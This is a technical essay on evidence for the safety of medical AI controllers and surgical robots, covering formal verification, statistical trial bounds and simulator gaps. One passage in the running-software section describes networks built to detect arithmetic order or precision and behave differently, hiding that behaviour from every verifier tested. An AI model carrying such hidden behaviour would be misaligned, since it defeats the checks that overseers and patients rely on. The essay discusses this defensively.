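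The property also omits underdosing, which *Systematic Review of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models in Critically Ill Patients* links to treatment failure and bacterial resistance. *Vancomycin levels for Bayesian dose-optimization in critical care* found that 17 of 36 patients had too little exposure and five had too much. In that small group, a guarantee against overdosing would have addressed only the less common error.

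A developer could add a second property, that the concentration never falls below 10 mg/L once treatment is under way. *Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients* cites a 2009 guideline with that minimum. With the illustrative constants and a dose every 12 hours, keeping the concentration at or above 10 mg/L takes about 1,045 mg per dose, and the concentration then peaks at about 24 mg/L. No network can meet both this minimum and the 20 mg/L ceiling on that schedule, so the verifier would find a counterexample for every network. With about 370 mg every six hours, the concentration would stay between 10 and 14 mg/L. The proof would therefore fail because of the 12-hour schedule, which retraining could not fix.

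Even a formula about the right thing can be weaker than the sentence it formalizes. Sirman and colleagues introduce their safety property with a formula that requires only that some list of doses never takes the concentration past the limit, so a list of zeros satisfies it. Their main theorem covers the doses the controller actually chooses, so the mistake doesn't affect that result, but a theorem prover would have accepted a proof of the weaker formula.

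### The running software

Because the device rounds its numbers, the order of the operations affects the result. In double precision with rounding down, a computer working from left to right evaluates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 as 0 but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 as 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently on one kind of computer. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. An ordinary training run is very unlikely to produce such a network, so the attack mainly threatens manufacturers that buy networks from suppliers they cannot trust.

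A small medical controller can be defended well against rounding problems. Vancomycert's network has about 9,000 parameters, so it could run its operations in a fixed order on one processor. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, so engineers can bound the rounding error. The developer could then prove the dose condition with a margin larger than that bound.

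The verifier may contain errors. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems with hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including the 2023 version of Marabou. Vancomycert's Rocq proof takes Marabou's verdict as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, so it would not reveal an error in that verdict. The Marabou bug does not show that Vancomycert's result is wrong.

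The remedy is a certificate, evidence that a much simpler program can check. Suppose one branch of the verifier's search requires x ≥ 3, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 4. Adding the first two conditions gives x + y ≥ 5, which contradicts the third. By the Farkas lemma, any set of linear inequalities with no solution can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added to produce a contradiction like this. The certificate lists the multipliers for every branch, and the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the branches cover all cases.

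*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes how researchers produced such certificates for Marabou and then built a checker with a proof of correctness. That proof matters because *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that the checker inside Marabou calculates with rounded numbers. *TorchLean* (2026) applies the same idea in Lean. It treats outside verifiers as untrusted and uses a small program to check the bounds they export. Sirman and colleagues hope to replace their axioms with certificates.

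Simpler mismatches would pass all these checks. Vancomycert's specification counts white blood cells in thousands per microlitre. If a hospital computer sent 7,500 instead of 7.5, the input would fall far outside the verified range and the theorem would not apply. The network also rescales its inputs with averages from a separate file, so replacing that file changes the controller even if the network stays the same. The device should check each input against the verified ranges, refuse to dose if any input is out of range, and confirm that its files match the ones used in the proof.

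### Do these gaps defeat formal guarantees?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes that AI systems carry quantitative safety guarantees, which a verifier would derive from a mathematical model of the world and a written safety specification. Critics reply that such guarantees would apply only to crude approximations of the world, and at best over short periods. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that modelling the relevant biology is far beyond the state of the art.

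*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, not exact. A model that correctly puts a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the exact temperature. A commenter on the piece calls it "risible" to claim that such bounds can be both true and informative.

Each position holds for only part of medicine. Informative limits on drug concentrations look achievable, because the equations are simple and blood tests can check them. The critics are right for now about bleeding tissue during an operation. The essay recommends the approach for fields that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, and considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, as it does in surgery with a human operator.

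Some of the disagreement is about what the defenders promise. One critic took them to promise a failure rate of zero for AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can contain probabilities, so a proof may establish only that harm is sufficiently unlikely. For a dosing controller, a proof might show that at most 1% of patients would exceed the limit if their constants followed a stated distribution. That distribution would be an assumption that needs evidence from real patients.

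Critics also ask how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The essay proposes cryptographic authentication, which can tie a proof to an exact copy of the software but cannot detect a worn gear or a replacement camera that records colours differently. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British government research programme on such guarantees, still lists matching a proof to its machine among the open problems. Ammann also expects that, as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans must audit carefully.

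The programme has widened its scope. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency's tools, first meant for controlling physical systems, will also be used to verify software and hardware, partly because results come faster there. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. This common support for verified software covers a medical robot's control program, where the skull-base team found its corner fault.

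A guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and a monitor can check some of them during use. This answers the essay commenter's further objection that monitoring a system would be pointless if its guarantee were real. In the dosing example, the model predicts a blood concentration of 6.7 mg/L 12 hours after a first 1,000 mg dose. If the patient eliminates the drug at half the assumed rate, a blood test will show about 11.6 mg/L, and the controller can stop and call a clinician before it gives the next dose. A surgical robot has far less time, because an instrument can cut an artery before any monitor detects that the tissue has moved.

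## How many trials does a statistical claim need?

Proofs do not yet cover bleeding or freshly cut tissue, so the safety evidence for a robot that cuts has to come mainly from trials. The number of trials needed depends on how rare the harm must be. A prominent 2025 experiment in autonomous surgery succeeded in all eight attempts, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of almost one in three. Showing that a robot causes a particular serious injury no more often than surgeons do can take more than a thousand operations.

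### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so the outcome of one tells us nothing about the outcome of another. The chance that n trials pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen with only a small probability a:

(1 − p)^n = a, so p = 1 − a^(1/n)

If the robot's failure probability were above this bound, the probability of n trials without a failure would be less than a, so the bound holds with confidence 1 − a.

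The rule of three is a shortcut for finding the upper bound p on the failure probability, at 95% confidence, after n independent trials without a failure. The bound satisfies (1 − p)^n = a, where a is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln a. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so p is roughly 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the failure probability is at most about 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

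| Failure probability to rule out | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more trials, but each tenfold cut in the failure probability being claimed takes ten times as many.

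The last column shows what one failure costs. The developer now needs the value of p at which a run with at most one failure has probability a:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = a

If one of n trials fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, compared with about 3/n if none fail. A plan that tolerates one failure therefore needs 58% more trials to establish the same bound. If a developer plans 299 trials and one of them fails, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

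These formulas assume that the developer fixed the number of trials in advance, tested a single version of the system, and noticed every failure. The last condition is easy to overlook. *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of policies that steer a motorised endoscope, in which an operator recorded the outcome of each attempt. Reviewers scored the videos separately and agreed with the operator on all 546 trials they examined. Success meant that the tip passed through an opening, which is easy to see, whereas an injured bile duct may not be discovered until after the operation.

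### Eight gallbladders

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a robot by imitation to carry out the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal. The robot succeeded on all eight animal gallbladders outside the body without human intervention. According to the summary *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, people still loaded new clips and swapped the instruments, which is normally a surgical nurse's job.

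With n = 8, the upper bound on the failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 31.2%, so the experiment shows only that the probability of success exceeds 68.8% at 95% confidence. A robot that failed on one gallbladder in five would still succeed on all eight 17% of the time. If one of the eight procedures had failed, the bound would have been 47%.

The phase consists of 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder or placing the second clip on a duct. Counting each step as a trial gives 8 × 17 = 136 successes, and the formula puts the failure probability at no more than 2.18% per step. This lower figure adds no information about operations. If each step failed independently at that rate, the chance of 17 clean steps would be 0.9782^17, or about 69%, which is the original result.

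The 2.2% figure is not justified as a claim about steps either, because steps on the same gallbladder share the same anatomy. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included abnormal gallbladders in its cutting tests, some with the positions of the duct and artery swapped. A robot that mistakes one for the other may grab, clip and cut the wrong tube, and all of these errors have the same cause.

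Suppose the robot fails at every step on 20% of gallbladders and never fails on the rest. Its failure probability per step is 20%, yet it has a 17% chance of finishing eight gallbladders without a fault. A developer who then treated the 136 steps as independent trials would wrongly claim that the failure probability per step is at most 2.2%. This method should produce a false bound at most 5% of the time, but here it does so 17% of the time. Without an assumption about how the steps are related, the experiment bounds the failure probability per step at 31%, the same bound as for a whole gallbladder.

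Survey statisticians use a correction that covers the cases in between. With k steps on each of m gallbladders, and a correlation r between steps on the same gallbladder, the effective number of trials is

m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The 136 steps count as 136 effective trials if r is 0, but as only eight if r is 1. A modest correlation of 0.1 leaves about 52 effective trials and a bound of 5.6%. However, eight runs without a failure cannot be used to estimate r, because some failures must occur before anyone can see whether they cluster.

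A pooled success rate also counts a slipped grasp, which delays the procedure by a few seconds, the same as a cut in the wrong place, which can't be undone. The robot corrected some of its own mistakes, so "136 successes" means that every step eventually succeeded, and a claim about first attempts would need a different count.

### What counts as one trial?

The independent unit is usually the patient, animal or specimen, because repeated attempts on one specimen share whatever is unusual about it. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for training robots on the same phase of gallbladder surgery, contains over 18,000 demonstrations from only 34 pig gallbladders. A policy trained on it learns from many movements but few anatomies, and many tests have the same limitation.

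In a live suturing trial, Wang and colleagues' robot arm followed the thread correctly at 23 of 25 stitches, or 92%. The stitches came in five rounds of five, and three rounds had no failures. This is roughly consistent with the per-stitch rate, since a 92% chance per stitch gives a 66% chance of five successes in a row. But the trial supports a much stronger claim about single stitches than about full rounds. If all 25 stitches were independent, the failure probability per stitch would be at most 23% with 95% confidence. For a full round, with two failures in five trials, the bound is 81%.

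Ng and colleagues ran 231 insertion attempts on only six pig windpipes. They treated the windpipes as the independent units and the repeated attempts as technical repetitions. In the second group of three windpipes, their final policy succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its failure probability would be at most 44% with 95% confidence, but three windpipes are too few to support a general claim about windpipes.

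Six specimens can still support a comparison. The final policy was the best autonomous one on every windpipe, against three rivals on the first three and four on the others. If all the policies had been equally good, one chosen in advance would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance (4³ × 5³) of winning all six times. The researchers tested each policy in a block in the first group, so wear, practice or the order of testing could explain part of the final policy's advantage there, but they interleaved the policies in the second group. The evidence that this policy is better than its rivals is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how often it fails. An experienced and a novice human operator each succeeded in all 21 attempts on the second group.

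Researchers must also decide which attempts count. One of the four rabbit operations by Yee and colleagues failed because a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm at the hand-over, before the policy had moved it. Their results table attributes the abort to the controller, not the policy. Leaving that rabbit out would change the result from three successes in four to three in three and lower the upper bound on the failure probability from 75% to 63%. This could be reasonable for a claim about the policy alone, provided the rule for excluding such failures was set before the trial, but a claim about the robot has to include the failure because the patient needs the whole machine to work.

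### Matching surgeons on bile duct injury

Bile duct injury is the most feared technical error in gallbladder removal. Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, used US Medicare records from 2010 to 2021 to count injuries that needed surgical repair within a year. Among the 295,807 operations they compared, the rate was 0.23% for ordinary keyhole surgery and 0.72% for robot-assisted surgery. The review *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives rates for planned and emergency keyhole operations.

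| Benchmark | Injury rate | Injury-free operations needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any bile duct injury, emergency | 0.8% | 373 |
| Injury needing surgical repair, surgeon using a robot | 0.72% | 415 |
| Any bile duct injury, planned | 0.4% | 748 |
| Major injury, emergency | 0.3% | 998 |
| Injury needing surgical repair, keyhole | 0.23% | 1,301 |
| Major injury, planned | 0.1% | 2,995 |

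The choice of benchmark changes the size of the trial about eightfold. A developer could run a much smaller trial by comparing an autonomous robot with surgeons who use robots, because Mullens and colleagues found these surgeons' injury rate to be three times higher. A trial restricted to low-risk patients would need 1,996 injury-free operations, because the injury rate in keyhole surgery on these patients was only 0.15%.

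Even these numbers are optimistic, because they apply only if no injury occurs. A robot as safe as keyhole surgeons would injure about three patients in 1,301 operations and would have only a 5% chance of injuring none. A robot with half the surgeons' injury rate would have a 22% chance. For the safer robot to have about an 82% chance of passing, the trial would need roughly 8,450 operations and a rule that allowed up to 12 injuries.

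Kim and colleagues tested eight gallbladders, about one-fiftieth of the smallest benchmark. They tested only one phase of the operation, on tissue outside the body, and whether such specimens can predict injuries in patients is a separate question. They aimed to show that a robot can perform a long sequence of steps, and eight specimens are reasonable evidence of that.

### Choosing the best of many

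When a developer tests several policies and reports only the best score, that score tends to overstate the policy's true success rate, because picking the highest score favours policies that were lucky in testing. Suppose 31 policies each have a 50% chance of succeeding on any run, and a developer runs each one 16 times. The best will score 12 out of 16 (75%) on average, and there is a 28% chance that at least one scores 13 or more.

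Yee and colleagues ran each of their 31 simulated designs 16 times and chose the one that most often completed the approach (lifting the appendix, reaching the site and closing the jaw on tissue) without straining the port in the abdominal wall. The winner succeeded in 13 of its 16 runs (81%), and the nearest rival they name succeeded in 8 (50%). The gap is unlikely to be pure luck, because if all 31 designs had a true success rate of 50%, the runner-up would usually succeed in at least 11 runs. Still, the winner's true rate is probably below 81%.

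One remedy is to correct the confidence level for the number of designs tested. If a developer tests a single design and it succeeds in 13 of 16 runs, its success probability is at least 58% with 95% confidence. If that design is instead the best of 31, the developer can keep the same overall confidence by dividing the 5% risk of error among the 31 designs, which leaves 0.16% for each. The lower bound on the success probability then falls to 42%.

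The cleaner remedy is to test the chosen policy again on fresh trials and ignore the score that selected it. Yee and colleagues in effect did this when they retrained the winning design for the live rabbits, so selection among the 31 designs can't have inflated the live-rabbit results.

Small differences between policies can also be due to chance. Wang and colleagues ran 20 test episodes in each of 32 configurations. With two cameras and all the training data, the best policy succeeded in 15 of 20 episodes and the worst in 10. If two policies were equally good and had 25 successes between them, they would differ by at least five successes about 19% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute some dips in their results to chance. Chen and colleagues also ran 20 trials per setting, for several types of policy. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability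 of up to 14% in that setting.

### Stopping early

The table of trial numbers holds only if the developer chose one row before starting. Suppose a developer wants to claim a failure probability below 10% and plans 29 trials with no failures allowed. One trial fails, so the developer extends the test to 46 trials, where one failure is acceptable. After a second failure, the developer extends it again to 61, where two are acceptable. Each rule alone has just under a 5% chance of passing a robot that fails 10% of the time, but using all three in sequence raises that chance to 9.0%.

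Restarting the count after each failure is worse. If a rule demands 59 clean trials for a 5% claim, and the developer makes a trivial change after each failure and starts again, a robot that fails 5% of the time will eventually produce 59 clean trials in a row, on average after about 390 trials. An honest account would report all 390 trials and roughly 19 failures. Starting again is legitimate if the change fixed the fault, but the data from the new run can't show whether it did.

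Some early stops don't favor the developer. Ng and colleagues stopped testing one policy after 16 attempts because the operator had needed the emergency stop every time. The robot lunged forwards, typically within 0.15 seconds. They counted all 16 attempts as failures, so stopping early protected the equipment without making the policy look better.

Sequential tests let a developer check the results after every trial without inflating the risk of error. A simple version uses a running score that starts at 1. To test whether a robot fails less than 10% of the time, the developer multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90 = 1.089 after each success and by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 after each failure. The numerators are the probabilities of each outcome for a robot that fails 2% of the time, and the denominators are the probabilities for one that fails 10% of the time.

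If the robot fails 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. The score then does not grow on average, and the mathematician Jean Ville proved that the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and claim a failure probability below 10% with 95% confidence. This takes 36 trials without a failure, or 56 trials with one. The fixed plans take 29 and 46, so being able to check the results at any time requires seven to ten extra trials here.

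Robot researchers have developed sequential tests mainly for comparing policies. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a test for comparing two policies scored by success or failure. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to richer scores, such as partial progress through a task. These can reduce the number of trials needed, because a run that fails at the last step scores higher than one that fails at the first.

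Ranking 31 policies involves 465 pairwise comparisons, and splitting a 5% risk of error evenly would leave about 0.01% for each pair. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this loss by passing each settled pair's share of the risk to the pairs still undecided. With three policies, each of the three pairs starts with 1.67%. Once the test settles one pair, the other two have 2.5% each, and the last undecided pair gets the full 5%.

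Their method also chooses which policy to run next, concentrating on the comparisons that the next few trials are most likely to settle. The developer can stop at any time and report a partial ranking whose chance of containing any error stays within the chosen limit. In their experiments, the method needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than existing rigorous methods.

These tests show which policy performs better on average, but not whether the best policy is safe, because every policy in a ranking may cause harm too often. To claim that the best policy is safe, a developer still has to bound its failure probability on fresh trials.

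### Failures too rare to test for

Two papers from 1993 make the classic case that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers systems such as aircraft flight controls, where the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years, and testing a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years.

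One way around the problem is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. But the extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and each repair may introduce a new fault. Another way is to combine two separate components, each tested to a modest level, and multiply their failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli objected that multiplying is valid only if the components fail independently, and that testing for independence takes as many trials as testing the combined system.

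Their objection applies to a surgical robot with a safety filter. Suppose the policy and the filter each fail in 1 operation in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million operations. But suppose both rely on the same camera and fail only when smoke obscures the view, which happens in 1% of operations. Each then fails in 10% of smoky operations. Even if their failures are independent during those operations, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 operation in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate calculated by assuming independence across all operations.

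Fulton and Platzer consider it completely infeasible to prove statistically, by testing, that self-driving cars are safe, because their software is so complex. Surgery requires fewer trials, since patients and surgeons accept risks that airlines do not. But ruling out a harm that occurs in 1 operation in 10,000 still takes 29,956 trials without that harm. A laboratory that ran five trials a day for 250 days a year would need 24 years, and it would have to start again with each new version of the network unless the developer could show that the old results still applied.

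The other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean test gives in the future. With no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for some period without failure has about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. The eight gallbladders show a similar pattern. If every failure probability from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at the start, the chance that n clean trials will be followed by m more is

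(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After eight successes, the chance of eight more is 9/17, or 53%.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. Its advocates answer the classic argument by saying that developers rarely start with no evidence. They may have results from earlier versions, simulations or a proof about part of the system, and a method that ignores this evidence requires more trials than necessary. A Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that this particular robot meets the limit, which a confidence level does not.

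Prior knowledge helps only as much as there is evidence behind it. With the flat prior above, eight gallbladder trials without a failure give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 28%, barely better than the 31% bound. To conclude from the same eight trials that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 operations, the developer would need a prior worth 2,987 trials without a failure. Under that prior, the claim already has a 94.96% probability of being true, and the eight trials raise it to 95.00%, so almost all the confidence would come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini made the same general point that believing in extreme reliability after a modest test requires a strong belief in it beforehand.

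A more defensible prior might come from an earlier version of the same controller. Suppose that version completed 500 trials without a failure, and the developer counts each as half a trial of the new version. The old data then contribute 250 trials, and 49 failure-free trials of the new version bring the total to the 299 needed to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100. The weight of one half is the weak point. It should reflect how much the software, instruments and patients have changed, and the developer should set it before seeing the new results. A retrained network may fail in different situations from its predecessor, even if its average score is similar.

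A prior can also include the belief that a particular failure cannot happen at all. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of this but has no idea how likely the failure is if it can happen. After 300 clean trials, the chance that the next operation fails in this way is at most about 1 in 7,600, compared with 1 in 302 under the flat prior. The worst case is a failure probability near 1 in 300, because testing would probably have revealed a much more likely failure, and a much less likely one would add little risk.

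The trials do little to support the 90% itself. A robot that fails once in 10,000 operations will get through 300 trials without a failure 97% of the time, so 300 clean trials barely distinguish it from a robot that never fails. The evidence for the 90% has to come from elsewhere, such as a proof whose assumptions someone has checked against measurements. It may be possible to get such evidence that a small dosing controller cannot cause an overdose, but nobody has grounds for a prior belief that a camera-guided robot cannot mistake one duct for another.

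## Can simulators and animal tissue stand in for patients?

Every bound in the previous section assumes that the test cases are drawn at random from the same population as future patients. Early tests of a medical robot almost never meet this condition, because developers run them on simulators, plastic models, dead tissue and animals. Each of these differs from a patient in ways that can change how often the robot fails.

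### How test cases differ from patients

Dead tissue does not move with breathing. It also has no blood flow, so cut arteries do not bleed and a policy cannot fail by losing sight of its instrument in blood. Yee and colleagues trained their early policies on 533 demonstrations from only two dead rabbit specimens before they recorded any in live rabbits. Pre-training on these demonstrations did not change any decision in the live operations.

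Testing a robot only on low-risk patients would make it look safer than it is, because those patients fared better than average in the Medicare records on bile duct injury.

New instruments are another source of distribution shift. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take over a retractor, a metal hook that holds tissue aside, from a surgeon's hand. They tested it on a model abdomen, with 50 attempts for each of three retractors. The robot kept the tissue in place in 78% of attempts with the retractor it had trained on, 64% with an unfamiliar retractor of similar shape, and 50% with one that had a cylindrical handle.

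Developers also update controllers after testing them, and test results for one version are weak evidence about the next because a small change in training can have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues left out a step that smooths the training motions, the robot's rate of successful grasps fell from 90% to 54%.

A supervising clinician can hide a policy's failures. Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, trained a policy to steer a guidewire through the arteries towards the brain, as doctors do to remove a clot after a stroke. In a 3D-printed copy of one patient's arteries, the policy alone reached its target in 23% of attempts. In several modes where clinicians shared control, the success rate was 92% to 97%, about the same as the 95% they achieved by steering the robot themselves. A trial that recorded only the shared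 runs would have made the policy look reliable, even though it usually failed on its own.

Suppose a policy would injure 10% of patients without supervision, and the surgeon prevents 19 out of 20 of these injuries. The expected injury rate in the trial is then 0.5%, and there is a 22% chance that 300 operations pass without any injury. If a less attentive surgeon in another hospital prevents only 16 out of 20, the rate rises to 2% with the same software. A developer making a claim about the policy alone should count every takeover by the surgeon as a failure. A claim about the policy and surgeon together requires a trial with surgeons like those who will use the robot.

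### What a million simulated runs establish

A developer can easily collect a million simulated runs. If none fails, the rule of three gives a failure probability of at most three in a million, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the simulator. More runs reduce the random error in the estimate, but they don't reduce the difference between the simulator and a patient.

A real failure is either one that the simulator reproduces or one that it misses. Therefore

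patient's failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + probability that the simulator misses a real failure.

A developer can measure the last term only by running the same cases in the simulator and in reality. If the simulator misses no failure in 299 such pairs, the probability of a missed failure is at most 1% with 95% confidence. The sum is then about 1%, the same bound that 299 real trials without a failure would give on their own, so the million simulated runs do not improve it.

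Researchers often analyse simulated runs by statistical model checking, which combines a formal specification with trial statistics. The developer writes the property as a formula over time, such as "the tip never comes within 2 mm of the artery, and after any contact it retreats within half a second". A program checks each recorded run against the formula, and the share of runs that satisfy it gives a bound on the probability that a run will do so. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, note that the guarantee is a probability with a confidence level, as in any trial. Despite its name, the method does not prove the property for every input.

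The formula can also produce a margin for each run instead of a yes or no. Under the 2 mm rule, a run has a margin of 3 mm if the tip stays 5 mm from the artery, and −1 mm if the tip comes within 1 mm. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst and average margins among the runs that break the rule. If the worst is far below the average, it recommends a targeted analysis of rare, severe cases.

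### How far performance falls outside the simulator

Several surgical studies have each tested a policy both in simulation and on a real robot. Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to grasp and lift a sheet of tissue, using silicone as the tissue in the real test (*Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation*). Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from a video-generating network (*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*). The network takes a camera image and the robot's next commands and generates the images that should follow, and the policy responds to those images.

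| Study | Real test | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheikl and colleagues | Lifting a silicone sheet | 100% | 50% (16 of 32) |
| Fischer and colleagues | Guidewire in 3D-printed arteries | 81% | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | Grasping a retractor at a model abdomen | 94% | 90% (45 of 50) |
| The same study, without image masking | As above | 88% | 22% (11 of 50) |
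| Zbinden and colleagues | Clipping and cutting on pig gallbladders | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Shahid and colleagues found seven paired studies, in which the gap between simulated and real performance ranged from −10 to 50 percentage points. A negative gap means that the robot did better in reality. In *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (2025), for example, success was about 20% higher on the real robot than in simulation. The gap in one study is therefore a poor predictor of the gap in another.

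The causes differ too. Scheikl and colleagues separated the effect of the images from the effect of the robot's motion. A policy that saw simulated images while controlling the real robot succeeded from all 32 starting positions. A second policy, trained on simulated images altered to look real, succeeded from 25 positions when it saw such images and from 16 when it saw real camera images. Most of the loss therefore came from the images. Fischer and colleagues' policy received no images. Its inputs were the tracked positions of three points on the guidewire, the target's location and its own recent movements. It had also trained on the anatomy of the same patient, but it still lost 58 points. Friction, control delays or tracking errors may have been responsible, but the published figures do not separate them.

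Masking an image means blacking out everything except the object of interest, here the retractor. Without masking, the robot's grasp rate in *SimRetract* fell by only six points in simulation but by 68 in reality, because the real surroundings looked unfamiliar. Of the eight versions of the policy, the one with the lowest simulated grasp rate was third best on the real robot, and the one with the third-highest simulated rate was the worst. The correlation between the simulated and real rates is only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

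The retractor simulator also contains no deformable tissue. It can test whether the gripper holds the retractor, but not the most important outcome, which is whether the tissue stays where the surgeon put it. The real robot grasped the retractor in 90% of attempts and preserved the exposure in 78%.

Zbinden and colleagues tested six policies on four suturing tasks. Their simulator overstated the policies' success by an average of 14 points, and it sometimes showed a needle snapping into a gripper that was not aligned with it. A version trained only on recordings of successful attempts overstated success by 32.5 points. Overstating success is the dangerous kind of error for a safety claim. These results also cast doubt on the close agreement for the pig gallbladders, because the recordings used for that simulator contained successes and recoveries but no category of failures, and nine trials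 are too few to reveal a bias of even 14 points.

A faster successor, described in *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues, 2026), instead understated success by 12 points. Its results had a correlation of 0.70 with the real robot's across all four tasks, but −0.39 for handing over a needle and −0.24 for tying a knot. Policies that scored better in the simulator at these two tasks tended to do worse in reality. With only six policies per task, chance could explain either negative correlation, but Gamazo Tejero and colleagues also found a plausible cause in the simulator, which can distort a thread that folds or crosses over itself.

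*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that simulators should be judged by paired measurements rather than by how realistic their images are. Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real success rates would only justify ranking policies. A simulator that overstated every policy's success rate by 14 percentage points would rank the policies correctly but understate how often each one fails. Yee and colleagues stayed within this limit by using their simulator only to choose between designs.

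None of these studies measured how performance changes between a simulator and a patient. Their physical tests used silicone, plastic or dead pig tissue, and performance could change again in a living person.

### Sampling rare failures, and searching for them

Simulation is especially useful for situations that rarely arise in trials. Importance sampling simulates these situations more often than they occur in practice, then weights the results to correct for the difference.

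Suppose serious bleeding starts in 1% of operations, and a policy fails in 5% of those operations and never otherwise. Its overall failure probability is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If a developer simulates 1,000 ordinary operations, there is a 61% chance of seeing no failure at all. With importance sampling, the developer makes bleeding start in half of the runs:

| Type of run | Share in practice | Share in the test | Weight | Runs | Failures |
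|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 1% | 50% | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 | 500 | 25 |
| No bleeding | 99% | 50% | 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 | 500 | 0 |

Each failure has a weight of 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.05%, which is correct. The estimate is now based on 25 failures instead of an expected 0.5.

The calculation assumes that the simulator correctly shows how the policy handles blood and that the developer knows how often bleeding happens. If bleeding actually occurs in 3% of operations, the failure probability is three times as high. A single failure among the ordinary runs would have added 1.98/1,000, or about 0.2%, which is four times the whole estimate. The 500 failure-free ordinary runs rule out only failure rates above 0.6% in operations without bleeding, so the developer needs many more of them before claiming anything close to 0.05%. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues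 (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, report that researchers have used importance sampling to assess self-driving cars, but warn that the guarantee can be biased because the real mix of environments is hard to model.

Adaptive failure search is instead used to find failures. An optimisation program picks settings for a simulated run, such as tissue stiffness, lamp brightness and starting position, and records the run's margin. It then tries settings close to those with the smallest margins until a run has a negative margin, which is a failure. The search works well when failures cluster. In *SimRetract*, the robot failed to preserve the exposure with all three retractors at six of the 50 positions. If its failures with the three retractors had been unrelated, there would have been about two such positions.

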